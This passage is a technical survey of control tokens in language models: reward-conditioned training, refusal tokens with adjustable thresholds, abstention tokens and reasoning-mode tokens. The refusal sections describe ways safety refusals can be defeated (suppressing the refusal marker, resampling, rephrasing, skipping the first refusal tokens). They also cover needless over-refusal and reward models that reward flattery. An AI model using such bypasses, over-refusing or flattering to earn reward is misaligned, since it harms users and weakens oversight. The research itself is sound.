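One of their examples shows how small that part can be. One action gives a reward of 0.99 for certain, and another gives 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. Requesting a reward of 1 always selects the second action, for an average reward of 0.01. Requesting 0.99 would solve the problem, but the operator has to know to request it.

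Some difficulties remain even when a task's results involve no randomness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct such a task, in which the number of recordings needed grows as 10 to the power H/2, where H is the number of steps. A task of 20 steps needs ten billion. The method learns from the totals of whole trajectories, and a trajectory in which every step goes well can be extremely rare. A method that estimates the value of each state can combine the good half of one recording with the good half of another, which researchers call stitching. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the inability to stitch as the central limitation of the reward-conditioned approach.

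### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Paster and colleagues keep the prefix but change the number in it. They prove that an agent can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. The outcome "the agent took the large gamble" meets this condition, but a return of 5 does not, because it reveals that the gamble won.

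The method, ESPER, has three phases. First, a network sorts the trajectories into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalises clusters that help predict the environment's responses, so that winning and losing plays of the same gamble end up together. Without the reward, the network could avoid the penalty by putting every trajectory in one cluster. A second network then estimates the average return of each cluster. Finally, an ordinary return-conditioned model trains on these averages instead of the actual returns.

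In the gambling example, the clusters are the three actions, with averages of −5, −2.5 and 1. A request for 1 now selects only the safe option. Paster and colleagues also tested Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes failed to use the rightmost column, and a version of the number puzzle 2048. These are the best average results from any target, where 1.0 is the maximum:

| Task | Actual returns | ESPER | CQL |
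|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

In Connect Four, the model trained on actual returns sometimes played as if the opponent were about to make its usual mistake. *ACT* (2023) calls this "blind optimism about the dynamics" and conditions on advantage instead, meaning how much better an action is than the agent's average in that state. Both remedies replace a single outcome with an estimated average, so they depend on that estimate being good.

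### Reward scores for text

Writing a reply fits the favourable conditions quite well. The prompt is the starting state, which is allowed to vary. Each token is an action, and the next state is the text with that token added. If a fixed program scores the finished text, the same reply to the same prompt always gets the same score. Sampling is random, but it only affects which actions the model takes. If sampling happens to produce an excellent reply, the model can write that reply again and get the same score, whereas a gambler who pulls the same lever again may not win again.

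Quark, which Ximing Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022 to make language models less toxic, negative and repetitive, works this way.

1. Sample replies from the model and score them.
2. Sort all the replies by score, divide them into equal groups, and give each group its own reward token.
3. Train the model to write each reply given the prompt and its group's token, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's probabilities.
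4. Generate new replies with the top group's token, score them, add them to the collection and sort again.

The last step raises the limit on how much a label can boost a reply. Suppose there are five groups and, for some prompt, a fifth of the original model's replies belong in the top one, so the limit is a factor of five. Now suppose the collection holds 1,000 replies and the model adds 1,000 more that are as good as the old top group. There are now 1,200 replies of that standard, but the top fifth of the collection holds only 400. The top group's token now means the best third of the old top group, or about 7% of what the original model wrote, and the limit rises to about fifteen. Because the data improve between requests, the operator never requests anything outside the data.

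However, the groups pool replies to all prompts, and some prompts are harder than others. If no reply to a prompt reaches the top group, the training data has no examples of the top token with that prompt.

SteerLM, developed by Nvidia researchers in 2023, uses several scores. A model trained on human ratings scores each reply for attributes such as quality, humour and toxicity, and the language model learns to write replies given those scores. At inference, the user sets the scores. In control research, *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes versions of Decision Transformer that receive one target for reward and another for cost. More recently, Cui and colleagues used a similar method with a single score, placing one of five grades before pretraining documents.

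When a model takes several scores as input, setting them all to the maximum does not necessarily give the best results. The clearest figures come from image generation, where a fixed scorer also grades the finished image. In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026) scored about 16 million training images with seven reward models, covering qualities such as beauty, user preference and agreement with the caption, and trained a generator on the images with all seven scores as input. They then ran GenEval, which tests whether an image has the objects, colours and positions that the prompt describes. With every score set to its maximum, their best version got 68, against 57 for a model trained on the same data without scores. When they lowered only the beauty setting, to 0.625 of its maximum, the GenEval result rose to 75 and measured beauty fell from 6.28 to 5.24.

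A generator conditioned on beauty alone did much worse on GenEval than an otherwise similar model conditioned on all seven scores, getting 33 instead of 57. Users of the seven-score model can at least correct a bad trade-off without retraining, but they have to discover it first, and the label "maximum" doesn't indicate that there is one.

### Where luck returns in language models

The argument for text assumes a fixed scorer, but human raters differ. Suppose every rater gives a plain answer 4 out of 5, while half of them give a provocative answer 5 and the rest give it 1. The plain answer has the higher average, 4 against 3. But if each training example has only one rater's score, a request for 5 selects only the provocative answer. This is the same problem as the large gamble, except that the chance comes from disagreement among raters instead of a slot machine.

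Noise also hurts when the better answer is rare. Suppose a model writes a careful answer 10% of the time and a careless one 90% of the time, and raters approve 90% of the careful answers and 10% of the careless ones. Half of the approved answers are then careless, because 0.10 × 0.90 equals 0.90 × 0.10. When asked for an approved answer, the model gets approval only 50% of the time, although always writing the careful answer would get it 90% of the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use the same arithmetic to show that sometimes no target reward gets the best result.

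Averaging several ratings for each answer reduces the problem, as does using a reward model that predicts the average. Both reduce the effect of chance in the ratings, as ESPER's averages do for gambles. A reward model also makes errors, but they are consistent. If it overrates flattery, a request for a high score will reliably produce flattery and get that score.

Agents that take several steps have a harder version of the problem, because websites, tools and users respond in ways that the model doesn't control. Paster and colleagues list holding a conversation among the tasks where they expect trouble. Consider an agent that books travel. It can ask the user to confirm the date, which annoys them slightly and always earns 0.9, or guess the date, which earns 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. If half the guesses are right, a request for 1 makes the agent guess every time, for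 an average of 0.5. A perfectly consistent scorer wouldn't help, since the luck comes before the score. (Treating one's own past actions as evidence about the world is a separate error.)

The other weak point is a target above any reward in the data. The formula is undefined there because it would divide zero by zero, so the result depends on how the network extrapolates. This sometimes works, as when Chen and colleagues requested more than the best recorded score on the Atari game Seaquest and got it, but it isn't guaranteed to.

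Dufour and colleagues go beyond the top label in a different way. Their generator computes one output for the highest scores and one for the lowest, then moves past the high-score output in the direction away from the low-score one. In the ideal case, this multiplies an image's probability by the odds that it belongs with the high scores rather than the low ones, raised to a power that the user picks. The usual limit on how much conditioning can boost an output no longer applies, and an image that the scorers overrate gets the same boost as one that deserves its high score.

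## Tokens that announce a refusal

A refusal token is the model's own prediction, which the operator can read or overrule, whereas a quality label or target reward is a request from the operator.

Less than two months after ChatGPT's release, William_S (2023) proposed such a token in a forum post, *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models*. At the time, developers could train a chatbot to refuse by showing it inappropriate requests followed by elaborate apologies. William_S suggested putting a special marker, SORRYDAVE, before each apology. The provider would delete the marker before the user saw the reply and would stop users from typing it themselves.

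A provider can measure the probability of refusal from the marker (multiplying the token probabilities if it spans several tokens) and act on it instead of leaving the outcome to sampling. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, a user who sends that request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If the provider refuses whenever the probability of refusal is above 50%, all 100 attempts fail.

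William_S lists other uses. Developers could train the model to give the same refusal probability to requests that mean the same thing. A provider could look for requests that the model complied with despite a high probability of refusal, and for users who send many of them. Blocking the marker would let testers see what the model can do when its refusals fail, and might also help trusted users doing defensive work.

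The drawback is that anyone with unfiltered access to the model could block the marker too. William_S suggests training the model to refuse some requests even without it. The total probability of refusal is then

p(refusal) = p(marker) × p(refusal | marker) + p(no marker) × p(refusal | no marker)

If a refusal always follows the marker, p(marker) is a lower bound on the total probability of refusal. If the marker's probability is 0.6 and the model refuses half the time without it, the total is 0.8. But the remedy also prevents testers and trusted users from switching those refusals off. William_S also suggests training the model to give decoy answers that are wrong but hard to tell from real ones, so that an attacker would have to check every answer. A commenter on *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models* objected that users can always rephrase a request so that the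 refusal never triggers, which a marker does not prevent.

### Setting the refusal rate after training

Developers usually control how often a chatbot refuses by changing the share of refusals in its training data, so each new rate requires retraining. To make the rate adjustable in a single model, Jain and colleagues put [refuse] or [respond] at the start of every reply in the fine-tuning data. At inference, the program emits [refuse] if that token's probability exceeds a threshold T.

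Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) point out in *Do Stop Me Now* that trying out thresholds takes little compute. The model processes each test prompt once, without writing a reply, and the operator can then apply any number of thresholds to the stored probabilities.

Jain and colleagues also trained a version with a separate refusal token for each category of request. Its rule for the opening token is roughly this:

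1. Run the model on the prompt and read the probability of each decision token.
2. Find the most probable refusal token among the categories being controlled.
3. If its probability exceeds T, emit it.
4. Otherwise, emit whichever token is most probable overall.

The model then writes the rest of the reply. Suppose a user writes "Get me into this email account." The request might be an attempted break-in, it doesn't identify the account, and a chatbot may have no means of opening one. Suppose the model gives these probabilities:

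| Opening token | Probability |
|---|---|
| [unsafe] | 0.30 |
| [incomplete] | 0.20 |
| [unsupported] | 0.10 |
| [respond] | 0.40 |

With T at 0.25, [unsafe] passes and the model refuses on safety grounds. With T at 0.5, no refusal token passes. The most probable token is [respond], so the model answers, perhaps with the steps for recovering a password.

However, the probabilities of the three refusal tokens add up to 0.60, so under ordinary sampling this model would refuse more often than not. It answers at T = 0.5 only because the probability of refusing is split among three tokens, just as it is split among different wordings in a model without decision tokens. If an operator compared the sum with T instead, the model would refuse.

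Step 4 also limits what a high threshold can do. If [unsafe] had a probability of 0.45 and [respond] 0.25, the model would refuse even with T at 0.9, because [unsafe] would still be the most probable token. To get fewer refusals than greedy decoding gives, the operator has to suppress the refusal tokens or emit [respond] whenever the threshold isn't met. (The post-office example, where a threshold of 0.7 led to an answer, assumed the latter.)

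Suppressing one category doesn't guarantee an answer either. Without [unsafe], the remaining probabilities in the table rescale to 0.57 for [respond], 0.29 for [incomplete] and 0.14 for [unsupported]. If the token is sampled, the model would still decline 43% of the time, with a stated reason other than safety.

Separate tokens allow separate thresholds, which William_S had also suggested. SORRYDAVE would cover matters of politeness, such as a request for a racist joke, and trigger a refusal above 50%. A second marker, HELLNODAVE, would cover serious harm, such as bomb instructions, and trigger one above 1%. Those numbers imply a view about costs. If a needless refusal costs a and a harmful answer costs b, refusing is the cheaper choice when the probability of harm exceeds

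a / (a + b)

A threshold of 50% treats a harmful answer and a needless refusal as equally bad, and a threshold of 1% treats the harmful answer as 99 times worse. These ratios hold only if the token's probability matches how often such requests are harmful. Fine-tuning doesn't ensure that match, and it matters even more when a monitor relies on the probability.

### Training on requests that look alike

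Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on data that included about 10,000 refusals from the CoCoNot dataset. Besides dangerous requests, CoCoNot covers incomplete questions, tasks a language model can't do, questions without a settled answer, and requests that treat the model as a person. The training data also included about 1,000 contrast examples, which resemble the requests to refuse but which the model should answer. The test set had 1,000 prompts to refuse and 379 to answer.

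A second setting used time-dependent questions, and the model was meant to decline those about events beyond its training data. A question about last year's election can have almost the same wording as one about an election ten years ago, so the model can't use the topic to decide whether to decline.

Ai2's CoCoNot paper, *Broadening the scope of noncompliance*, gives exaggerated refusal as the reason for the contrast set. Even a few contrast examples can help. Suppose many training requests contain the word "kill" and, without contrast examples, all of them are labelled [refuse]. A model that refuses whenever it sees "kill" then has almost no loss on the decision token, so training does little to teach it a subtler rule.

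If we add one harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, for every ten harmful ones, a model that relies on the word alone does best by giving all of them a refusal probability of 10/11, or 0.91. Its loss on each harmless example is then −ln(1/11), or 2.4, and it can only reduce that loss by learning what separates the two kinds of request.

A threshold can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones if the model gives the refusal token the same probability for both. If that probability is 0.91 for every request containing "kill", the program refuses all of them at a threshold of 0.90 and answers all of them at 0.95 (assuming it emits [respond] below the threshold). The threshold sets the balance between refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones, but how well the model can tell them apart depends on its training data.

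Jain and colleagues compared models with and without tokens by their F1 scores, which combine precision (here, the share of refusals that were right) with recall (the share of prompts that called for a refusal and got one). F1 can mislead here because most of the test prompts called for a refusal. A model that refused all 1,379 prompts would have a precision of 72.5% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.84 out of 1. If answering counted as the positive result instead, the same model would score zero. A model with tokens also has a different score at each threshold, while a model without them has only one. Unless an operator picks the threshold on separate prompts, the comparison will therefore overstate the benefit of the tokens.

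Jain and colleagues could control a single kind of refusal by raising or lowering the probability of its category token at inference. Training with such tokens may also make the categories more distinct inside the network. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes two experiments in steering models by adding a vector to their activations. In ordinary chat models, vectors for eleven refusal categories were about equally effective at making the model refuse and differed mainly in how they changed the wording of the refusal. Fine-tuning with category tokens produced separable vectors that researchers could use to control several categories.

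Pretraining also affects how well a refusal token works. Removing medical tokens from the pretraining text makes it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions in prose, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports much the same benefit for a refusal token. The form of the refusal therefore seems to matter little here.

### What follows the token

The model may still comply after [refuse], and the risk is probably greatest when an operator forces a token to which the model gave a low probability. But there is evidence that the opening of a reply strongly affects the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that even models without safety training give fewer harmful replies when the researchers start the reply with a refusal phrase. It argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens, so bypassing those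 tokens can undo much of its effect.

For an operator, a mismatch between the token and the text is more serious when the token is [respond]. If the model emits [refuse] and then starts to comply, ordinary software can guarantee a refusal by discarding the text and returning a stock apology. If the model emits [respond] and then refuses, the operator has no stock answer to substitute.

Refusal-gated decoding, which keeps a greedy draft only if it reads as a refusal, avoids the mismatch by checking the text itself. In experiments by Howard and colleagues on seven models, direct sampling at a temperature of 2.0 kept only 91.9% of the refusals that greedy decoding gave. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal in ten samples.

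With the gate, the models kept 98.3% of their refusals, and the median delay for other replies rose by only 2.2–4.3%. A variant that predicts the refusal from the model's activations cut that increase to at most 0.5%. Separate classifiers that screened the prompts kept a similar share of refusals, but on one test set they triggered greedy decoding for up to 77% of the prompts the model would have answered, which defeats the purpose of a high temperature. The gate preserves the model's behavior under greedy decoding, including its needless refusals.

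Kainan and Zychlinski get a similar signal from the first token alone, without training the model. For about 3,000 chats, they recorded the probability of every possible first token (or the top 20, for commercial models). A simple classifier sorted the chats into refusals, greetings, thanks and ordinary conversation by comparing each one with its three nearest neighbours. It classified 97.4% to 99.8% of chats correctly, depending on the model.

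The task was fairly easy, though, because a classifier could do well just by detecting harmful topics. The refusals were replies to plainly harmful prompts, the ordinary chats came from a general instruction dataset, and the labels reflected each prompt's source rather than what the model went on to write. Two other observations suggest that the classifier detects more than harmful topics. When a system prompt forbade a recipe for Black Forest cake, the probabilities for a request for that recipe moved towards those of the refusals. Ordinary requests with missing material, such as one to translate "the sentence below" with no sentence below, also fell near the refusals.

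So an ordinary model may already signal a refusal in its first token, although an operator needs a classifier to read the signal.

### Refusing before or after the reasons

A refusal token makes the model commit before it has written anything about the request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether committing first causes needless refusals. They took 256 harmful requests paired with refusals and had another language model move or remove the refusal sentence in the replies, while keeping the reasons for refusing nearly the same. They fine-tuned base models on each version, along with 1,024 general instructions.

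These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. XSTest-Safe and OKTest contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a high rate of compliance is good. MaliciousInstruct contains harmful requests, so a low rate is good.

| Training replies to harmful requests | XSTest-Safe | OKTest | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| Refusal in the middle of the reasons | 58% | 52% | 3% |
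| Reasons, then refusal | 60% | 54% | 4% |
| Refusal only | 48% | 44% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 6% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 46% | 4% |
| One of 15 differently worded refusals, then reasons | 55% | 55% | 2% |

Moving the refusal from the beginning to the end raised compliance with the harmless requests in XSTest-Safe from 39% to 60%, and removing it raised compliance to 71%. Training with "Thank you for asking!" lowered compliance almost as much as training with an explicit refusal, although the phrase doesn't refuse anything. In training, it came before explanations of why a request was harmful, so the model could learn to use it as a refusal token.

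Kim and Kim argue that a fixed opening encourages the model to rely on superficial cues. They tested this by adding a refusal sentence only to the roughly 51 training replies to requests containing a particular word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless requests containing it dropped from 88% to 72%, while models trained with other keywords stayed at 88% or 90%. The result for "money" was less clear, because compliance with harmless money requests fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the keyword, but also fell to 42% with each of the other keywords.

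The length of the replies doesn't explain the gap. When Kim and Kim cut the reasons to one sentence, about as long as a refusal, the model still complied with 74% of XSTest-Safe prompts. The gap also appeared in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. More safety data made refusal-only training worse. With 2,048 examples instead of 256, compliance with XSTest-Safe prompts fell from 48% to 16%, compared with 70% for training on reasons only.

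Leaving out the refusal may make models slightly less safe. Compliance with MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6% on Llama and from 0% to 6% on Mistral-7B. On four tests with adversarial prompts, though, average compliance was almost the same with and without the refusal (21% and 20% for Llama).

These results count against leading with the verdict, but they don't directly test refusal tokens. Kim and Kim's models had no [respond] token or adjustable threshold, and their general instructions were a random sample rather than contrast examples chosen to resemble the harmful requests. A higher threshold might recover some of the lost answers if harmful requests still get higher refusal probabilities than harmless ones. But Kim and Kim also found that training with an opening refusal concentrated the model's first-token probabilities on fewer options, for both harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes.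 If both kinds of request end up with a refusal probability near 1, no threshold will separate them well.

Reasoning about a request before replying can help, but how the model learns to do this seems to matter. Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts of their finished models, and this did not close the gap. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead put reflection on the request into the training replies. Their method, *Think Before Refusal*, significantly reduced needless refusals across 15 models while maintaining safety. *FalseReject* (2025) found that needless refusals persisted across 29 models. Fine-tuning on its structured reasoning about harmless requests that look harmful also reduced them. A developer could combine the approaches by training the model to reason, then emit a refusal token, then reply. The operator would still get a probability and a threshold, but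 only after spending compute on the reasoning.

*You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single token, but places it in the model's input. The method trains this prefix token (as few as 4,096 numbers) and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It filters the training data strictly and gives more weight to difficult cases. The paper reports a better balance between safety and helpfulness across 9 models and 10 datasets. The token can change which requests the model refuses, but because it is the same for every request, an overseer can't learn anything about a particular request from it.

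### Tokens for not knowing

A model may also decline because it doesn't know the answer. This is harder to teach with a fixed set of examples, because a question that one model should decline may be easy for another. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, let the model's own mistakes supply the labels. They added an [IDK] token to Mistral-7B and continued its pretraining on about a billion tokens of ordinary text. Wherever the model's top prediction was wrong, they moved part of the training target from the correct token to [IDK]. That part was

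λ = ½ × (1 − p(correct token) / p(most probable token))

Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of", and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.6 and "France" 0.3. Then λ is 0.25, and the target becomes 0.75 for "France" and 0.25 for [IDK]. Because λ can't exceed one half, the target never gives [IDK] more probability than the correct token.

A model could avoid mistakes by emitting [IDK] everywhere, a case of decision collapse. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues added a penalty of −ln(1 − p([IDK])) wherever the model's top prediction was right. In models with 70 and 160 million parameters, the share of questions answered correctly collapsed anyway.

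These are the results for Mistral-7B on factual questions rephrased as sentences to complete. The original model always answered. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Dataset | Original: correct | With [IDK]: correct, of answers given | With [IDK]: correct, of all questions | With [IDK]: questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2% | 88.5% | 65.5% | 74% |
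| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 72.5% | 52.0% | 72% |
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1% | 71.1% | 40.6% | 57% |
| PopQA | 35.5% | 78.1% | 20.5% | 26% |

On TriviaQA the model gave far fewer wrong answers and no fewer correct ones. On PopQA it lost about two fifths of its correct answers. A simpler method, which discards an answer if its first token has a low probability, answered almost the same share of PopQA questions correctly (20.6%). But it answered about 11% of them wrongly, compared with about 6% for the model with [IDK]. So the extra training did improve on using the original model's probabilities alone.

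The training signal is rough because several words could often come next in ordinary text, and the method counts a reasonable guess as a mistake if the author wrote something else. Cohen and colleagues still expected the model to learn to recognize when it really doesn't know something, and the results on factual questions mostly support this.

[IDK] replaces an answer rather than introducing one, and it can appear anywhere in the text. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) applies the same idea to long reasoning, with a token that can end the text at any step and trigger a fallback, such as a refusal. Red flag tokens, which mark harmful text partway through a reply, also appear after the writing has begun. A model may have a fair chance of solving a problem at the start but almost none after a mistake, and a decision made before the reasoning can't take that into account. The drawback of deciding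 later is that an overseer can't know at the outset whether the model will give up.

The first word of an ordinary model's reply often shows that the model is about to say it doesn't know. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* collected 17 such openings from ten models, including "Unfortunately" and "Beyond". Two annotators read each opening with the next ten tokens and judged whether the reply was declining or answering. They disagreed in 2.4% of cases.

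Developers can also use rewards to teach a model when to decline. According to *KARL* (2026), the usual reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, tends to make models more confident and less likely to abstain. This is to be expected, because if a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know". In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), models also earned a reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

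If the reward for declining is r, and a wrong answer earns nothing, the model does best by declining whenever its chance of being right is below r. The reward therefore works like Jain and colleagues' threshold, except that the developer must set the reward before training, while an operator can change a threshold for each user.

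## Training a model to choose its own mode by reinforcement learning

It is harder for a developer to label which questions need long reasoning than which requests a model should refuse, because the need for reasoning depends on the model. One model may immediately answer a problem that another solves only after several thousand tokens of reasoning. Reinforcement learning doesn't require these labels. The model answers questions with and without long reasoning, and training makes the approach that earns more reward more likely.

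The choice of mode matters because reasoning models typically write 5 to 20 times as many tokens as ordinary ones (Fang, Ma and Wang, *Thinkless*, 2025). Many recent models therefore have a long mode, which writes a chain of thought before the answer, and a short mode, which answers directly. In Alibaba's Qwen3 series, the user can pick the mode with a tag in the prompt. Fang and colleagues trained a model to pick for itself by making the first token of every reply a mode token, [short] or [long].

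### Learning both modes

The model must first be able to answer in both modes. Fang and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that always reasoned at length, and trained it to imitate two answers to each question. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, wrote the long answer, and a small mathematics model wrote the short one. Each answer began with the token for its mode. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and this version is paired because each question has both a long and a short answer.

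In the paired data, every question appears once with each mode token, so the loss on the first token is lowest when the model gives each mode token a probability of one half. The model therefore doesn't learn from this data which mode suits which question. This is deliberate, because reinforcement learning can only compare the modes if the model uses both.

Training on paired data, where the long and short answers come from the same questions, may blur the difference between the two modes. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared paired data with data in which the long and short answers came from different questions. The unpaired data made answers in the short mode substantially shorter, while accuracy in both modes stayed almost the same.

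### When a short answer pays

Thinkless gives each reply one of three rewards:

- 1 for a correct answer after [short]
- 1 − γ for a correct answer after [long], where γ is between 0 and 1
- −1 for a wrong answer in either mode

Let p_short and p_long be the model's chances of getting a question right in each mode. The average rewards are

short: p_short − (1 − p_short) = 2 × p_short − 1

long: (1 − γ) × p_long − (1 − p_long) = (2 − γ) × p_long − 1

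The short mode earns more when

p_short > (1 − γ/2) × p_long

If γ is 0.2, the short mode earns more reward on average only when it is more than 90% as accurate as the long mode. If the long mode is right 80% of the time, the cut-off is 72%. A short mode that is right 75% of the time earns 0.50 on average, against 0.44 for the long mode, so the model maximizes its reward by answering directly, even though it loses five percentage points of accuracy. As with a reward for "I don't know", the developer has to decide before training how much accuracy to give up for a shorter response.

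Fang and colleagues measured both modes after distillation by inserting the mode token themselves. These results are for the largest of their three datasets. AIME is a difficult American competition, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Benchmark | Short mode correct | Long mode correct | Short as a share of long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.0% | 82.5% | 99% |
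| MATH-500 | 72.8% | 83.6% | 87% |
| AIME 2024 | 8.0% | 30.7% | 26% |

The rule applies to each question separately, so a benchmark's average is only a guide. With γ at 0.2, we would expect mostly short answers on GSM8K, a mixture on MATH-500 and mostly long answers on AIME.

If the model has no chance of solving a problem in either mode, both modes earn −1, so the reward does not favour the mode that uses less compute.

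### Group-relative policy optimisation

Fang and colleagues based their training on group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which judges each reply against other replies to the same question. It repeats these steps:

1. Sample a group of replies to one question. Thinkless uses eight.
2. Give each reply its reward.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each reply's reward. The result is the reply's advantage.
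4. Make every token more probable in replies with a positive advantage, and less probable in replies with a negative one.

Two limits keep the steps small. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, since the model wrote the reply. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its starting version.

With γ at 0.2, a group of four replies might look like this:

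| Mode token | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| [short] | Right | 1 | +0.6 |
| [short] | Wrong | −1 | −1.4 |
| [long] | Right | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| [long] | Right | 0.8 | +0.4 |

The average reward is 0.4. The advantages add up to −0.8 for [short] and +0.8 for [long], so training should make the model more likely to reason at length on similar questions, without anyone having to label this one as hard.

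Every token in a reply, including the mode token, gets the same advantage, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes as a simplifying default.

### Why the choice collapses

GRPO in its original form averages the loss over the tokens of each reply. If a reply has T tokens after the mode token, the mode token's share of the loss is 1/(T + 1). That share is about 0.002 for a short reply with T = 500 and about 0.000125 for a long reply with T = 8,000. The same advantage therefore moves [short] about 16 times as strongly as [long].

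This slows learning about the long mode in both directions, but the model still drifts towards short answers because the rarer mode gets larger advantages, as the common mode dominates the average reward. Rare short replies combine large advantages with a large weight, so if they do well the model moves towards them quickly, whereas the large advantages of rare long replies have almost no weight. With the lengths above and equal differences in reward, a model that picks [short] 10% of the time moves towards it about six times as fast as a model that picks it 90% of the time moves back.

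Reinforcement learning can cause decision collapse, in which the model makes the same choice for every input. Thinkless sampled 1,024 replies at each training step. With ordinary GRPO, the number of long replies fell below 10 within 120 steps, and the model answered both hard and easy questions in the short mode. *AdaThinking-E* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse in models that answer questions about documents.

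*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identifies a second cause. Suppose four short and four long replies are all correct. With γ at 0.2, the average reward is 0.9 and each long reply has an advantage of −0.1, so training makes every token of the correct reasoning in those long replies slightly less probable.

Original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The rewards in this group hardly differ, so the division turns −0.1 into −0.94, exactly the advantage a wrong answer gets in a group of eight short replies of which half are wrong. Thinkless omits this division, following a variant called Dr. GRPO, whose developers argued that GRPO's normalisation introduces length and difficulty biases.

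### Separating the mode from the answer

Fang and colleagues' main remedy is to give the mode token its own term. If L₀ is the loss on the mode token and L₁ to L_T are the losses on the rest of the reply, the two versions are

ordinary: (L₀ + L₁ + … + L_T) / (T + 1)

decoupled: α × L₀ + (L₁ + … + L_T) / T

They set α to 1/1000. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this halves the mode token's weight in the 500-token reply and multiplies it by eight in the 8,000-token reply. The change works by giving the mode token the same weight in both replies.

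With α as large as 0.5, the model learned to choose much sooner, but it could assign a question to the long mode before its short answers had time to improve. With α at 1/1000, the model at first chose the long mode more often, because long answers were more accurate. The share of short answers then rose as the short mode got better and the model learned which questions suited that mode.

These are the results after 600 steps, compared with the original model, which always reasons at length:

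| Benchmark | Original: correct | Original: tokens | Thinkless: correct | Thinkless: tokens | Thinkless: long replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.5% | 1,919 | 84.2% | 624 | 13% |
| MATH-500 | 86.1% | 5,675 | 81.8% | 2,555 | 52% |
| AIME 2024 | 28.0% | 18,063 | 27.3% | 7,099 | 100% |

The model reasons at length where the reward rule predicts it should. On GSM8K, it used a third of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. On MATH-500, its accuracy fell by 4.2 points, or about 21 of the 500 problems. The choice of mode caused only part of that drop, because none of the distilled models scored above 83.6% in the long mode, so at least 2.5 points were lost before reinforcement learning began.

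The model picked [long] every time on AIME, so that result provides little evidence about how it chooses a mode. It still used 61% fewer tokens, and that reduction came entirely from shorter reasoning.

Fang and colleagues also tested a router, a separate 7-billion-parameter model that judged each question's difficulty and picked the mode. It did slightly better than Thinkless on GSM8K, with 85.9% correct and 563 tokens. On AIME it sent fewer than half of the problems to the long mode and got only 16.7% right. A separate model can judge how hard a question looks, but it hasn't learned from the other model's failures.

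### Keeping both modes in play

Xu and colleagues avoid penalizing correct long answers by leaving length out of the reward. They compute the advantages from correctness alone, then add a small bonus for correct short answers. They also reduce the effect of length on the weights and boost the mode token. Starting from the same fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, their method scored 84.6% on MATH-500 and their rerun of Thinkless scored 78.5%, both with about 70% short answers. Much of Thinkless's accuracy loss is therefore avoidable.

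*ADaPT* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and applies the efficiency reward only to the mode token. The rest of the reply earns a reward only for being correct. The reward for choosing the long mode is a weighted average of two gaps: how far the short mode's accuracy falls below a set standard, and how far it falls below the long mode's accuracy. With equal weights and a standard of 50%, if the short mode gets a question right 80% of the time and the long mode 90%, the reward is (−0.3 + 0.1)/2, or −0.1, which discourages long reasoning. If the short mode gets it right 30% of the time and the long mode 70%, the reward is (0.2 + 0.4)/2, or +0.3.

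To measure both accuracies, Li and colleagues force half of the replies to each question to start in each mode. This keeps both modes in the training data, but it interferes with clipping. Clipping compares a token's current probability with its probability when the reply was written, which for the first token is now always one half. With a limit of 20%, the permitted range is 0.4 to 0.6. Once the model gives [long] a probability of 0.6, further success with it has no effect, so the model can never strongly favor one mode for any question. To solve this, Li and colleagues cap how much weight the change in probability can give an update to the first token, but never cancel the update.

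On seven benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter ADaPT model averaged 62.7% with 1,031 tokens, compared with 63.3% and 1,540 tokens for ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only correctness. The gap was larger on olympiad problems, at 35.8% against 39.5%. But the ADaPT model scored 40.2% on those problems when Li and colleagues forced it to reason at length, so its ability to reason was intact and it lost accuracy by choosing the short mode too often. An operator can correct that without retraining by moving the cut-off on the mode token's probability, as with a refusal token.

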